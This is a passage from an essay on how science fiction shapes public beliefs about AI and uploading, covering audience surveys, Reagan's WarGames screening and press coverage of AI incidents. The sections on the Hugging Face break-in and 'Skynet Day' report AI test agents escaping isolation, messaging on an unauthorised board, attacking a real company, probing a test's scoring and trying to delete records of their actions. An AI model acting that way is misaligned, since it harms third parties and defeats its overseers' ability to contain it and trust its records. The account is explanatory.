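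Their language model derived from *R.U.R.* the principle that a robot should not start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". A later step in the process treated self-defence as a loophole and amended the rule to forbid a robot from defending itself if doing so poses any risk of harm to a human. Under the amended rule, Čapek's Robots are in the wrong from their first act of resistance, no matter how the factory treats them.

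It would be better to record three things separately: whether the machine kills, whether people harmed it first, and whether the film portrays it sympathetically. Ava and the Terminator would then get different entries, and readers could count the facts that matter to them. They would still have to decide whether a prisoner who kills her jailer is hostile, which people disagree about even when the prisoner is human.

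## What watching science fiction does to beliefs about AI and uploading

To find out how films affect beliefs about AI, researchers have to study viewers, because a count of hostile machines on screen, however accurate, can't show whether viewers come to fear AI. Viewers know they are watching a story, many of them now use AI themselves, and the same film can leave one person worried and another wanting a robot.

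### How a story could change a belief

The oldest proposed explanation of how science fiction might affect beliefs is cultivation, which the communication researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed in the 1970s. They studied television as a whole and thought that heavy viewers would gradually come to see the world as television portrays it. Later researchers applied the idea to single genres. By the same reasoning, heavy viewers of science fiction would gradually come to believe that the world is as science fiction usually portrays it.

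A simple model makes the prediction clearer. Let $b_n$ be a viewer's belief after $n$ films, $m$ the belief that the films imply, and $r$ the share of the remaining gap that each film closes. Then

$$b_n = m - (m - b_0)(1-r)^n$$

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI would turn on people, the films she watches imply a 70% chance, and each film closes 1% of the remaining gap. (These numbers are invented.) Her first film raises her estimate by 0.6 percentage points, too little for her to notice, but after 50 films her estimate is 34%. Cultivation therefore predicts that people's beliefs move slowly toward whatever view the films present, and move further the more they watch.

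A single story can change beliefs through narrative transportation, the experience of being absorbed in a story. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed in 2000 that people absorbed in a story are more open to what it implies, partly because they argue with it less. On this account, the most absorbed viewers should change their beliefs the most, in a direction that depends on the story. *Pantheon* is told largely through Maddie Kim, who wants her uploaded father back, so an engrossed viewer might come to sympathize with uploads even though one of them murders a family. The two routes can also work together if absorbing films close more of the gap than dull ones.

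People also judge things partly by what comes to mind first. If Maya thinks of the Terminator as soon as a pollster mentions AI, it may affect her answer even if she finds the film ridiculous. If ease of recall influences beliefs in this way, reminding people of films just before the question should change their answers, though the effect would presumably fade.

A film can also supply a plot, with roles and turning points, that people use as a template when they describe the future. Such a template would make some futures easier to describe without making them seem more likely. It could also reach people who have never seen the film, through jokes and conversation.

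Most research on the subject relies on surveys of how much science fiction people watch and how they feel about a technology. These surveys can show whether the two are correlated, but they are poor at showing which of these routes is responsible.

### Reminding people of killer robots

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment that tested whether reminding people of science fiction affects their opinions of autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of such weapons and which hit science fiction films and series they had seen, several of which featured killer robots. Half the sample got the film questions first, as a reminder. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

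They wrote on the politics website Good Authority that neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier poll, Carpenter had also found that support for a ban campaign didn't depend on whether people read the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a neutral description. She concluded that people fear the weapons themselves and that the label doesn't add to that fear.

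People who had seen many killer-robot films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and reminding the most devoted viewers of the films strengthened their opposition. Young and Carpenter inferred that these films influence a subculture of science fiction fans but have no significant effect on everyone else.

That goes further than the design allows. Participants were randomly assigned the reminder, so it could well have caused the stronger reaction among fans. But the fans had chosen their own films over many years, and people who already distrusted military machines may have enjoyed *The Terminator* more. The sample can't have included many devoted fans either. If they made up a tenth of it, about 50 of them got the reminder and 50 didn't, and the difference between those groups has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

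Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained in their own words why they feared such weapons. This is some evidence against ease of recall as the explanation, though people don't always know what prompted a thought.

### Two surveys from 2020

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the same Americans twice, which few researchers in this field have done. They questioned 1,936 adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again in September and October. They could therefore check whether heavy viewers differed from other people in the first survey and whether they had changed their minds by the second. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it.

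When 1,936 people were asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction, and only 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Regular viewers of science fiction were more likely to give an example from it, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger. People who mentioned a film or series were no less supportive of AI than others.

Science fiction viewing didn't predict a change in support overall. It did once Brewer and colleagues took two other habits into account: following technology news ($N$) and talking about new technology with friends, family or co-workers ($T$). Each runs from 0, for less than a few times a month, to 3, for nearly every day. According to their coefficients, each step up the same scale for science fiction viewing went with a difference in later support of about

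$$0.02 + 0.06N - 0.09T$$

after allowing for the person's earlier support. Someone who watches science fiction nearly every day is three steps above someone who rarely does, so the formula gives these differences between them:

| | Rarely talks about technology | Talks about it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| **Rarely follows technology news** | +0.06 | −0.75 |
| **Follows it nearly every day** | +0.60 | −0.21 |

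For a person with average habits ($N = 1.6$, $T = 1.15$), each step makes almost no difference (about 0.01). Different people could therefore have opposite tendencies even though there is no overall link.

Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news encourages viewers to take friendly machines seriously and dismiss menacing ones. In 114 news stories from the period, 55% presented AI as a tool of progress and 33% as something that might get out of control. Conversations may do the opposite, because people enjoy talking about a murderous computer more than a helpful one. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody asked the respondents which films they had seen or what they had said about them. The pattern is also weak. Accounting for how the three habits combine raised the share of variation the model explained from 48.5% to 49.3%. The largest figure in the table describes people who talk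 about technology almost daily but rarely follow news about it, which is probably a small group.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 where they got their information about AI. Nearly half mentioned entertainment. About 19% of the whole sample thought that AI could take over the world, and those who mentioned entertainment were no more likely than others to think so. They were more likely to expect AI to take jobs or spy on people, but so were people who got their information from the news.

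Whether people found screen AI realistic seemed to matter more. Of those who did, 24% thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who didn't. Nader and colleagues report this relationship as significant, but their test probably included undecided respondents as well. Without them, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The other differences were larger. Among people who took a side on both questions, 83% of those who found screen AI realistic were optimistic about AI's future, compared with 64% of those who didn't. Those who found it realistic also had four times the odds of saying they could imagine feeling affection for an AI. Of the people who rated each title, 54% called the AI in *Her* realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films, so someone who thinks films get AI right may be thinking of *Her* rather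 than *The Terminator*. People's beliefs about AI could also come before their judgments of the films, since anyone who already expects machines to take over will find *The Terminator* more realistic.

Both surveys record beliefs from about two years before ChatGPT, when few respondents had talked to a machine that could hold a long conversation.

### Why the findings point in different directions

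Young and Carpenter found that heavy viewers of science fiction were more opposed to weapons that decide whom to kill, while other researchers have found heavy viewers more in favour of AI research. Part of the explanation is that the surveys covered different technologies, and someone can oppose such weapons and still be enthusiastic about AI research.

The effect of a fictional machine also depends on the message that accompanies it. Brewer and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Bingaman and others in 2021, in which participants saw pictures of AI with a text about it. Some saw menacing machines such as Skynet, and others saw harmless helper robots. Support for AI was lowest among people who got a menacing picture with a warning that AI might get out of control, and highest among those who got a helper robot with a text about progress. The experimenters assigned the pictures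 and texts, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys, though looking at a picture is very different from watching a film.

Films may also make people more comfortable with a strange technology simply by showing it in use. In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and others, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are than people who watched a different film. People with a clearer idea also felt more connected to such robots, but the experimenters didn't control how clear each person's idea was, so the film may not have caused that feeling.

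David Kirby, who studies how films portray science, argues that a film can act as a prototype by showing a large audience that a technology would be useful and could work. Even a horror film can do this. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), which is about virtual reality, helped create enthusiasm for the technology. A cultivation theorist who had counted only the film's harmful scenes would have predicted the opposite.

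### Who approves of uploading

Unlike virtual reality, uploading has never been available to try, so stories should have more room to influence what people think of it. In February 2024, the survey firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 US adults whether they supported developing technology to upload human minds to a computer. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), the average was 1.72, slightly toward opposition.

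Respondents also reported how often they watched science fiction, from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). Each step up this scale was associated with 0.27 points more support, after adjusting for age, income, religion, politics and other factors. For an otherwise average person, support would be about 1.4, below the neutral point, if they rarely watched science fiction and about 2.2, above it, if they watched nearly every day. Following science and technology news had a stronger association with support, at 0.42 points per step.

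How much television and film people watched overall had no significant correlation with their support for uploading. This fits poorly with the original form of cultivation, which was about television as a whole. The version for single genres does better, but nobody has counted how often fiction makes uploading look good, so it can't predict whether viewers should favour it. The result would count against cultivation if most of the stories were grim, like *Black Mirror*'s "White Christmas", but would support it if most were appealing, like "San Junipero".

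Absorption didn't explain the link between viewing and support either. The survey asked regular viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt when they watched science fiction. Absorption accounted for an estimated 0.03 points of support per step of viewing, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.12. For terraforming (making other planets habitable), the estimate was 0.15 and clearly above zero.

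This isn't a strong test of narrative transportation. People who rarely watched science fiction automatically got a zero for absorption, which makes absorption hard to separate from how often people watched. The question was also about science fiction in general, and someone absorbed by *Star Wars* may never have seen a story about uploading.

People who watched more science fiction liked the idea of uploading more, but they were not significantly more likely to think it would ever be developed.

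*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, a 2018 paper by Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, reports four studies of moral judgments about uploading, with 952 participants in total. Participants read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines, which replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's activity to a computer. When the machines shut down, his body falls limp and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants judged whether he had acted wrongly.

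Science fiction enthusiasts were less disapproving. In a pilot study of 268 Americans, each extra point on a seven-point scale of enthusiasm was associated with 0.10 points less disapproval, also on a seven-point scale. Among 160 visitors to a library near Helsinki, it was associated with 0.24 points more approval. From the bottom to the top of the enthusiasm scale, the difference is 0.6 points in the first study and 1.4 in the second.

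The scale, though, measures how much people like science fiction as well as how much of it they have seen, because it includes statements such as "I think science fiction is an interesting topic". In both studies, people also answered the science fiction questions before they read the story. Young and Carpenter found that being reminded of science fiction made fans react more strongly, so the order may have widened the gap between fans and everyone else.

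The library visitors read different versions of the story, in which the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. Their judgements didn't differ significantly between versions, but only about 40 people read each one, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Across the four studies, whether the scientist's body died didn't seem to affect judgements either. This is surprising, because the body's death largely determines whether viewers have to choose between a person and a copy.

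Several other traits predicted people's judgements. People who cared a lot about moral purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned uploading more. Those who feared death or condemned suicide approved of it more, which suggests that they saw the scientist as escaping death rather than killing himself. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), Laakasuo said that his team had repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust but still couldn't explain it.

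Older people were more disapproving of mind upload. Laakasuo's team, quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, takes this as a sign that early exposure to the idea in books and films makes people more accepting. Older people were also less supportive in the 2024 survey, even after adjusting for how much science fiction people watched. But they might be warier of any drastic new technology, whatever they watched as children.

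Beliefs about death may matter as much as films. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, gave 1,007 people a similar story and scored their approval from 1 to 7. Average approval was 4.58 among people who believed that nothing survives death, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. People who felt their lives mattered in the universe approved less, whatever they thought happened after death. These analyses were exploratory, so they need to be repeated with new participants.

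That survey's analysis didn't include science fiction, but it suggests another explanation for the link between watching science fiction and approving of uploading. If people who don't believe in an afterlife watch more science fiction, viewers will approve of uploading more even if the films don't change anyone's mind. The pilot study gives some reason to doubt this, because science fiction enthusiasts still approved more after the researchers controlled for religiosity. But religiosity isn't the same as belief in an afterlife, and in the 2024 survey, how important people considered religion didn't predict their support for uploading.

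### Bad futures are easier to describe

None of these surveys shows whether films affect what people can imagine. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, 30 between October 2021 and April 2022 and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. None were studying science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. To separate imagination from expectation, the interviewers asked each student to describe a very bad future with AI and robots, and a very good one, without worrying about how likely they were. They asked separately what the students expected.

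More than half the students said a bad future was easier to talk about than a good one. They described bad futures with uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do, often by referring to *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. About a third used a film as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would know the rest. One student's entire answer was "Like the Matrix!" The good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with better health care, smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap.

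Few of the students took the films as predictions. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Students usually thought that it exaggerates something true, and that anything so extreme was probably 100 or 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so unfairly negative, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

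These interviews fit the template route better than cultivation. Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction unprompted, although most of them didn't care for it. One student had never seen *The Terminator* but still felt influenced by it. A survey that only measured viewing would count that student as unexposed.

It is less certain that films cause the gap. People may find bad futures easier to describe on any subject, because a disaster has a plot, unlike a world where everything works. One student gave a similar explanation for why films are so gloomy. Vicsek and Pinter could test this by asking people to describe good and bad futures involving a technology that films mostly ignore, such as better batteries. If the gap were just as wide, films would be an unlikely cause.

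They recommend an exercise called backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works out the steps to reach it. This could help people describe good futures whether or not films caused the problem.

The students in the second round relied less on films and more on their own experience of programs like ChatGPT. They also worried about more immediate problems, such as false information and lost jobs. For some, AI's rapid progress made the films seem more plausible, while others thought that using AI showed how exaggerated the films were. Each round had a different group of only 30 students, so some of the change could be due to who took part. But it makes sense that films would matter less once people can use AI themselves.

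Films can also make AI seem unreal instead of dangerous. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* quotes a participant in a health care focus group who first came across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and took it for "a fantasy world".

### Fans choose their films

The main weakness of the surveys is that people decide for themselves what to watch. Suppose that enthusiasm for technology has a correlation of 0.5 with watching science fiction and 0.5 with supporting uploading, and that films have no effect whatsoever. Viewing and support will still have a correlation of

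$$0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

In the 2024 survey, the link between viewing and support was about 0.2 on a roughly comparable scale, so enthusiasm alone could produce a link of that size. The survey analysis adjusted for how closely people followed science and technology news, which probably removes some of the difference in enthusiasm, but not all of it.

*The shallow of your smile* studied 303 people's attitudes to devices that alter the emotion in a speaker's voice. People who knew more science fiction found these devices slightly more acceptable. Hardly any famous films are about altering voices in this way, so it seems more likely that science fiction fans are readier to accept new technology in general than that films changed their views of these devices.

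Differences in age and education can mislead researchers in the same way. Vicsek and Pinter cite a 2017 paper by Liang and Lee as evidence that younger and better-educated people may fear AI less. If those groups also watch more science fiction, it will appear to reduce fear even if it has no effect. Researchers can adjust for age and education, which are easy to ask about, but not for traits they haven't measured.

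Surveying the same people twice lets researchers account for their initial beliefs. Brewer and colleagues did this and found no overall effect of viewing. But their surveys were only about six months apart, and if cultivation takes decades, most of it would have happened before the first one.

Asking people whether films influenced them is also unreliable. Eight of the students Vicsek and Pinter studied said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight brought it up anyway. They may still have been right, because people can mention a film without believing it. And someone who says *The Terminator* made her afraid can't know how she would have felt without seeing it.

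Experiments avoid most of these problems. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, there was no evidence that they reduced people's trust in politics. The stories weren't about AI, but AI films might similarly change something other than fear.

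### The experiment that would settle it

The ideal experiment would randomly assign people to watch different films for several months. One group would watch films about hostile AI, another films about friendly AI, a third stories about uploading, and a fourth equally exciting films with no artificial minds. Everyone would answer questions beforehand, just afterwards and six months later. A separate organisation should ask the questions and mix them with others on different subjects, so that participants don't guess what the researchers hope to find.

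The number of films matters a great deal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two groups, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each, where $\sigma$ is how much answers normally vary. Suppose that people's estimates of the chance that AI turns on us have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. In the earlier example one film moved Maya by 0.6 points, and detecting that would take about 28,000 people per group. Twenty films would move her by about 11 points, which would take about 85. If she had already seen 50 such films, another 20 would move her by only 6.6 points, and the experiment would need about 230. An experiment with a single film could therefore easily miss cultivation even if it were real.

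The same experiment could help to tell the routes apart:

- For cultivation, the researchers would vary the number of films and see whether beliefs shift further with each one.
- For ease of recall, they would remind a random half of each group about the films just before the last survey.
- For templates, they would ask everyone to describe a good and a bad future, and have judges who don't know the groups rate the detail. If films supply templates, the descriptions could become more detailed while expectations stay the same.
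- For transportation, it isn't enough to ask who felt absorbed, because absorbed viewers may have been more sympathetic to begin with. Interrupting the films for a random half of viewers would reduce absorption without changing the story.

Even this experiment couldn't recreate a childhood of watching films, and few adults have never heard of the Terminator. If the group that watches no AI films already has the template, comparing the groups will understate the template's effect.

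Uploading is a better subject in that respect because fewer people know the stories. A staggered release can also allow a comparison without a laboratory experiment. The second half of *Pantheon* came out first in Australia and New Zealand, so pollsters could have asked people about uploading before and after the release, both there and in similar countries where it wasn't yet out. A small audience would have made any effect hard to detect. If 2% of adults watched it and it moved each of them by ten points, the national average would have moved by 0.2 points.

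## Films in government decisions and in news of real AI incidents

Presidents can act on their fears in ways that few people in audience studies can. By popular account, two American presidents each watched a film about a dangerous computer and then issued an order. In July 2026, journalists named a real AI incident after a film. In cases like these, a film might draw attention to a problem, suggest a motive for the machine, or only add a good story to a decision officials had already made.

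### Reagan's question about *WarGames*

*WarGames* (1983) opens with a drill in which many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys, so engineers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, put a computer called WOPR in charge of the launch. David Lightman, a teenager hunting for computer games, reaches WOPR by telephone and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR keeps playing after he disconnects, feeding NORAD false reports of a Soviet attack and then trying to launch the real missiles. David and WOPR's designer stop it by making it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

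The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, weren't sure an outsider could really get into NORAD's computer. According to *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016), they asked Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation computer scientist who had helped design software for the real one. Ware had been warning about break-ins over networks since 1967. He told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

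Lasker's parents were friends of the Reagans. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, he says he called Nancy Reagan's office and arranged a screening at Camp David. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, attended and remembers Nancy Reagan breaking the silence at the end to ask whether it could really happen.

According to Kaplan, Reagan met his advisers and 16 members of Congress the following Wednesday to discuss arms talks. Reagan put down his notes, described the film's plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey told him a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". Kaplan says the question set off a series of memos and studies that led, 15 months later, to NSDD-145, a directive on computer security.

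### What the records show

Some of this story comes from documents made at the time, and some from people talking about it long afterwards.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames* | Official list of his screenings |
| 8 June 1983 | He asks Vessey whether it could happen | Later accounts |
| About 15 June 1983 | Vessey answers | Later accounts |
| 29 August 1983 | Officials meet to rewrite a 1977 directive | Note written the next week |
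| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145 | The directive |

The Reagan Library's list of screenings establishes the date of the viewing. An early source also supports the claim that the film stayed on his mind. In *The Child Monarch*, a review of Lou Cannon's biography written about two years after Reagan left office, Hertzberg says Reagan "couldn't stop talking about" it. Vessey's reply is harder to check because Kaplan, who drew on interviews and Reagan Library documents, doesn't say in his article which of them the quotation comes from.

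The White House directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) doesn't mention a film. This is only weak evidence against Kaplan, since a president would be unlikely to cite a film in a security directive even if it had prompted the directive.

The CIA kept an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a note dated 7 September. The note describes a small group that a member of the National Security Council's staff had set up to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met 12 weeks after the screening and worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Adding computers "significantly changes the scope" of the old policy, according to the note, which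 also describes the NSA's role as controversial.

Formally, NSDD-145 updated a six-year-old policy. Reagan's question could explain why the update came that summer and why it included computers, but there are other possible explanations. In August 1983 the country learned about the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and elsewhere. The NSA's own hacking was also a reason to worry. Kaplan says that Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer and later drafted the directive, knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and assumed that those countries could eventually do the same.

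Latham was also an old friend of Ware's and had learned about the danger from him early on. Ware had told the screenwriters that their plot was possible, so when Reagan asked his experts to check the film, their answer came partly from Ware too. The film and the expert opinion were therefore not independent, although Ware was right and Latham had other evidence.

*WarGames* most likely drew a president's attention to a problem that specialists had already identified, and may have led to a policy sooner. David Kirby calls this "the WarGames effect". He told MEL Magazine that scientists often advise on films hoping to frighten people into supporting a cause. Ware doesn't quite fit this pattern, because the screenwriters approached him.

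### A directive about break-ins

NSDD-145 made the NSA's director the "national manager" for the security of government systems, with power to set standards and examine the systems for weaknesses. The government was only to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, assist private companies. Kaplan describes the directive more broadly than its text supports, as putting the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, including business and personal ones.

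Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, still objected to giving a spy agency a domestic role, and he sponsored the Computer Security Act of 1987, which overrode the directive. The NTISS's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), made under the directive, shows that the new system was operating two years after the directive was issued. MEL Magazine is therefore probably wrong that privacy concerns stopped the directive's main committee from ever being formed.

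The technology lawyer Kevin Bankston told MEL Magazine that congressional committees also watched clips from *WarGames*, and described it as realistic, when they were considering the first federal laws against hacking, the forerunners of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. This is better evidence of influence than the directive, because the legislators were using the film while they made the law. But they also had real hackers to consider. One of the 414s testified before a House subcommittee in September 1983, and the same subcommittee produced a report on computer security the following April, according to testimony by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

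None of these measures dealt with the AI in the film. WOPR is dangerous because people gave it control of the missiles and it can't tell a game from a war. David's break-in only triggers it. NSDD-145 covers interception and unauthorised access, but doesn't address whether a computer should be able to launch a weapon. One passage is still missing from the published text, but the corresponding paragraph in an undated White House draft with the same title is about foreign governments buying property, so the missing passage probably isn't about a system like WOPR.

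The film's creators cared about the AI part. Lasker recalls that General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD, liked the message that humans should stay in control, and complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to remove people to save time. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was a model for the main character, says that officials put more people in the loop after Reagan saw the film, but he gives no evidence. The best-documented effect of a film about AI on government policy therefore concerns hacking.

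People have since drawn other lessons from the same screening. Hertzberg remembers the plot as a teenager saving the world from "trigger-happy Pentagon generals" and leaves out the computer that tries to start the war. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2018) used the film to advise Donald Trump before he met Kim Jong Un. According to the piece, *WarGames* weighed on Reagan because he feared an accidental launch, and he supported missile defence for the same reason. But he had announced the missile defence programme in March 1983, before the film came out. Weinberg, who was at the screening, denies that films changed Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, and says Reagan watched them to be entertained.

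### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The story about Joe Biden has much less evidence behind it. When he signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on 30 October 2023, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain, a rogue AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched it with Biden and told the AP that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

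Reed did not claim that the film led to the order, and the dates make that very unlikely. Biden joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023, before the film opened in American cinemas on 12 July. On 21 July, the White House said it was already developing an executive order. The film may have made Biden more eager to sign the order, but nobody has produced evidence that its text or timing changed after he saw the film.

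Reed was also a senior official explaining a new policy to reporters, and the anecdote helped him by making a long, technical order easy to write about and showing an 80-year-old president keeping up with the subject. Much of the order dealt with fraud, discrimination, privacy and jobs, which had nothing to do with a machine like the Entity. It also required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models.

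Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. If the film strengthened Biden's resolve, its effect on federal policy lasted less than 15 months.

### The Hugging Face break-in

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task with many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at computer security, and the agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

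Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

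METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

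Brangham and Norris reported on *PBS NewsHour* that some agents tried to delete records of what they had done. Their guest, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, read out a message in which an agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". He blamed OpenAI for lacking a system to detect such a message and alert somebody.

### "Skynet Day"

The Associated Press called 22 July 2026 "Skynet Day" in an article that WTOP carried. The article describes the name as "the new shorthand" but doesn't quote anyone using it. In the films, Skynet's day is the day it attacks, but by 22 July the break-in at Hugging Face had been over for more than a week, and the public alarm was the new development.

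There was a precedent in 1983, when reporters called the affair of the 414s "the *WarGames* case". That name fitted well, since both the film and the news were about young people getting into important computers by telephone. Skynet fits its case less well:

| | Skynet | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| What people intended | To put it in charge of strategic defence | To test it in isolation |
| What set it off | People tried to switch it off | A task in a test |
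| Apparent motive | Self-preservation; it saw people as a threat | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Unity | One mind acting as a whole | About 700 of 1,200 took part |
| Harm | Three billion deaths | A break-in at a company |

In both cases, a system did something its makers hadn't intended, reached computers it wasn't supposed to reach, and acted before anyone stopped it. But METR found no sign that the agents hated or feared people. A system pursuing a high score could also have a reason to avoid interruption, so the attempts to delete records don't necessarily show guilt or malice.

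*WarGames* would have been a better comparison. WOPR isn't hostile either, and its game endangers people only because it is connected to real missiles. OpenAI's agents were likewise working on a test that turned out to be connected to a real company. But WOPR doesn't know that real people are at risk, while at least one agent had written that its target belonged to a third party.

The name also made the incident seem more isolated than it was. According to the AP article, OpenAI said that nothing like it had happened before. But on 30 July, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Those break-ins were less dramatic and were not given a name taken from a film.

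### How reporters used the films

The AP article opens by saying that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, "did warn us". It later says that Skynet "is not at hand" and that Cameron probably wasn't trying to warn anyone, since according to legend the idea came to him in a fever dream. A reader who stops after a few paragraphs will see the warning but not the qualifications.

The remarks it quotes from Cameron are older than the incident at Hugging Face, so none of them is a judgement on it. In 2023 he told the Canadian broadcaster CTV that turning AI into a weapon was the biggest danger, because "you have no ability to de-escalate". In a 2024 video, he called the Skynet problem "an actual thing". His best-known line, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen", appears in an AP list of AI films on WTOP's website. The list refers to actors being on strike, so it probably dates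 from 2023 too. The same list states as fact that Reagan's questions about *WarGames* led to early protections for government computers. Because the list is about AI films, readers could easily assume that the policy was about AI as well.

In September, Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow asked in NPR's *Cineplexity* how films about killer AI influence the way people make sense of the news. Detrow chose *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. The lesson he took from *The Terminator* was that an AI with too much power will seize control and "come to kill you", though he didn't think AI was close to taking over nuclear silos. METR found no evidence of the motive that the film gives AI.

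Geoff Brumfiel, who covers science for NPR, chose *Ex Machina* as his comparison. He was frightened to realise at the end of the film that he had never known what Ava was thinking. He had the same reaction to the agents' messages, which he found "zany" and weird, and he wasn't sure that a *Terminator* scenario was coming yet. His comparison leaves the agents' motive open, which fits the evidence better. But it also implies that nobody could have foreseen the attack, whereas Marcus complained that the agents had written down their intentions and OpenAI hadn't checked.

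Military officials have used the films in a similar way. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the phrase "the Terminator conundrum" for the possibility that machines could kill without a human decision before people had agreed on any rules. The Pentagon had had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, so he was giving a familiar name to an existing problem. More recently, when news emerged of Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, a Reddit user wrote that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name. The Israeli military says that its analysts check the results independently. Whether those checks are adequate depends on the officers who approve the strikes, whereas Skynet wages its war without human approval.

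The PBS interview didn't mention any films. Brangham used the word "rogue", though he admitted that it might not be appropriate, and Marcus said that everyday language has few other words for such behaviour. But they spent most of the interview on what OpenAI had failed to do. Marcus wanted measures that would make sense whatever the agents were trying to achieve: industry standards for monitoring and containing agents, and criminal liability for companies that ignore the standards and cause harm.

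## Whether film comparisons mislead people about AI risk

When reporters compared OpenAI's agents with Skynet, they suggested a motive that METR's investigation didn't support. Critics who object to such comparisons in general argue that stories aren't evidence, that storytellers add false features for drama, that rogue-AI plots distract from present harms, and that people fear an AI takeover only because of films. These critics include both people who believe AI could kill everyone and people who consider that belief science fiction.

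### Stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been warning about advanced AI since the early 2000s. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that when he raises the subject, more than half the time people start talking about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. His objection runs roughly like this:

1. Storytellers invent events and choose them because they make a good story.
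2. Events invented and chosen that way don't show how likely anything is in the real world.
3. So nobody should change their estimate of AI risk because of what happens in a film.

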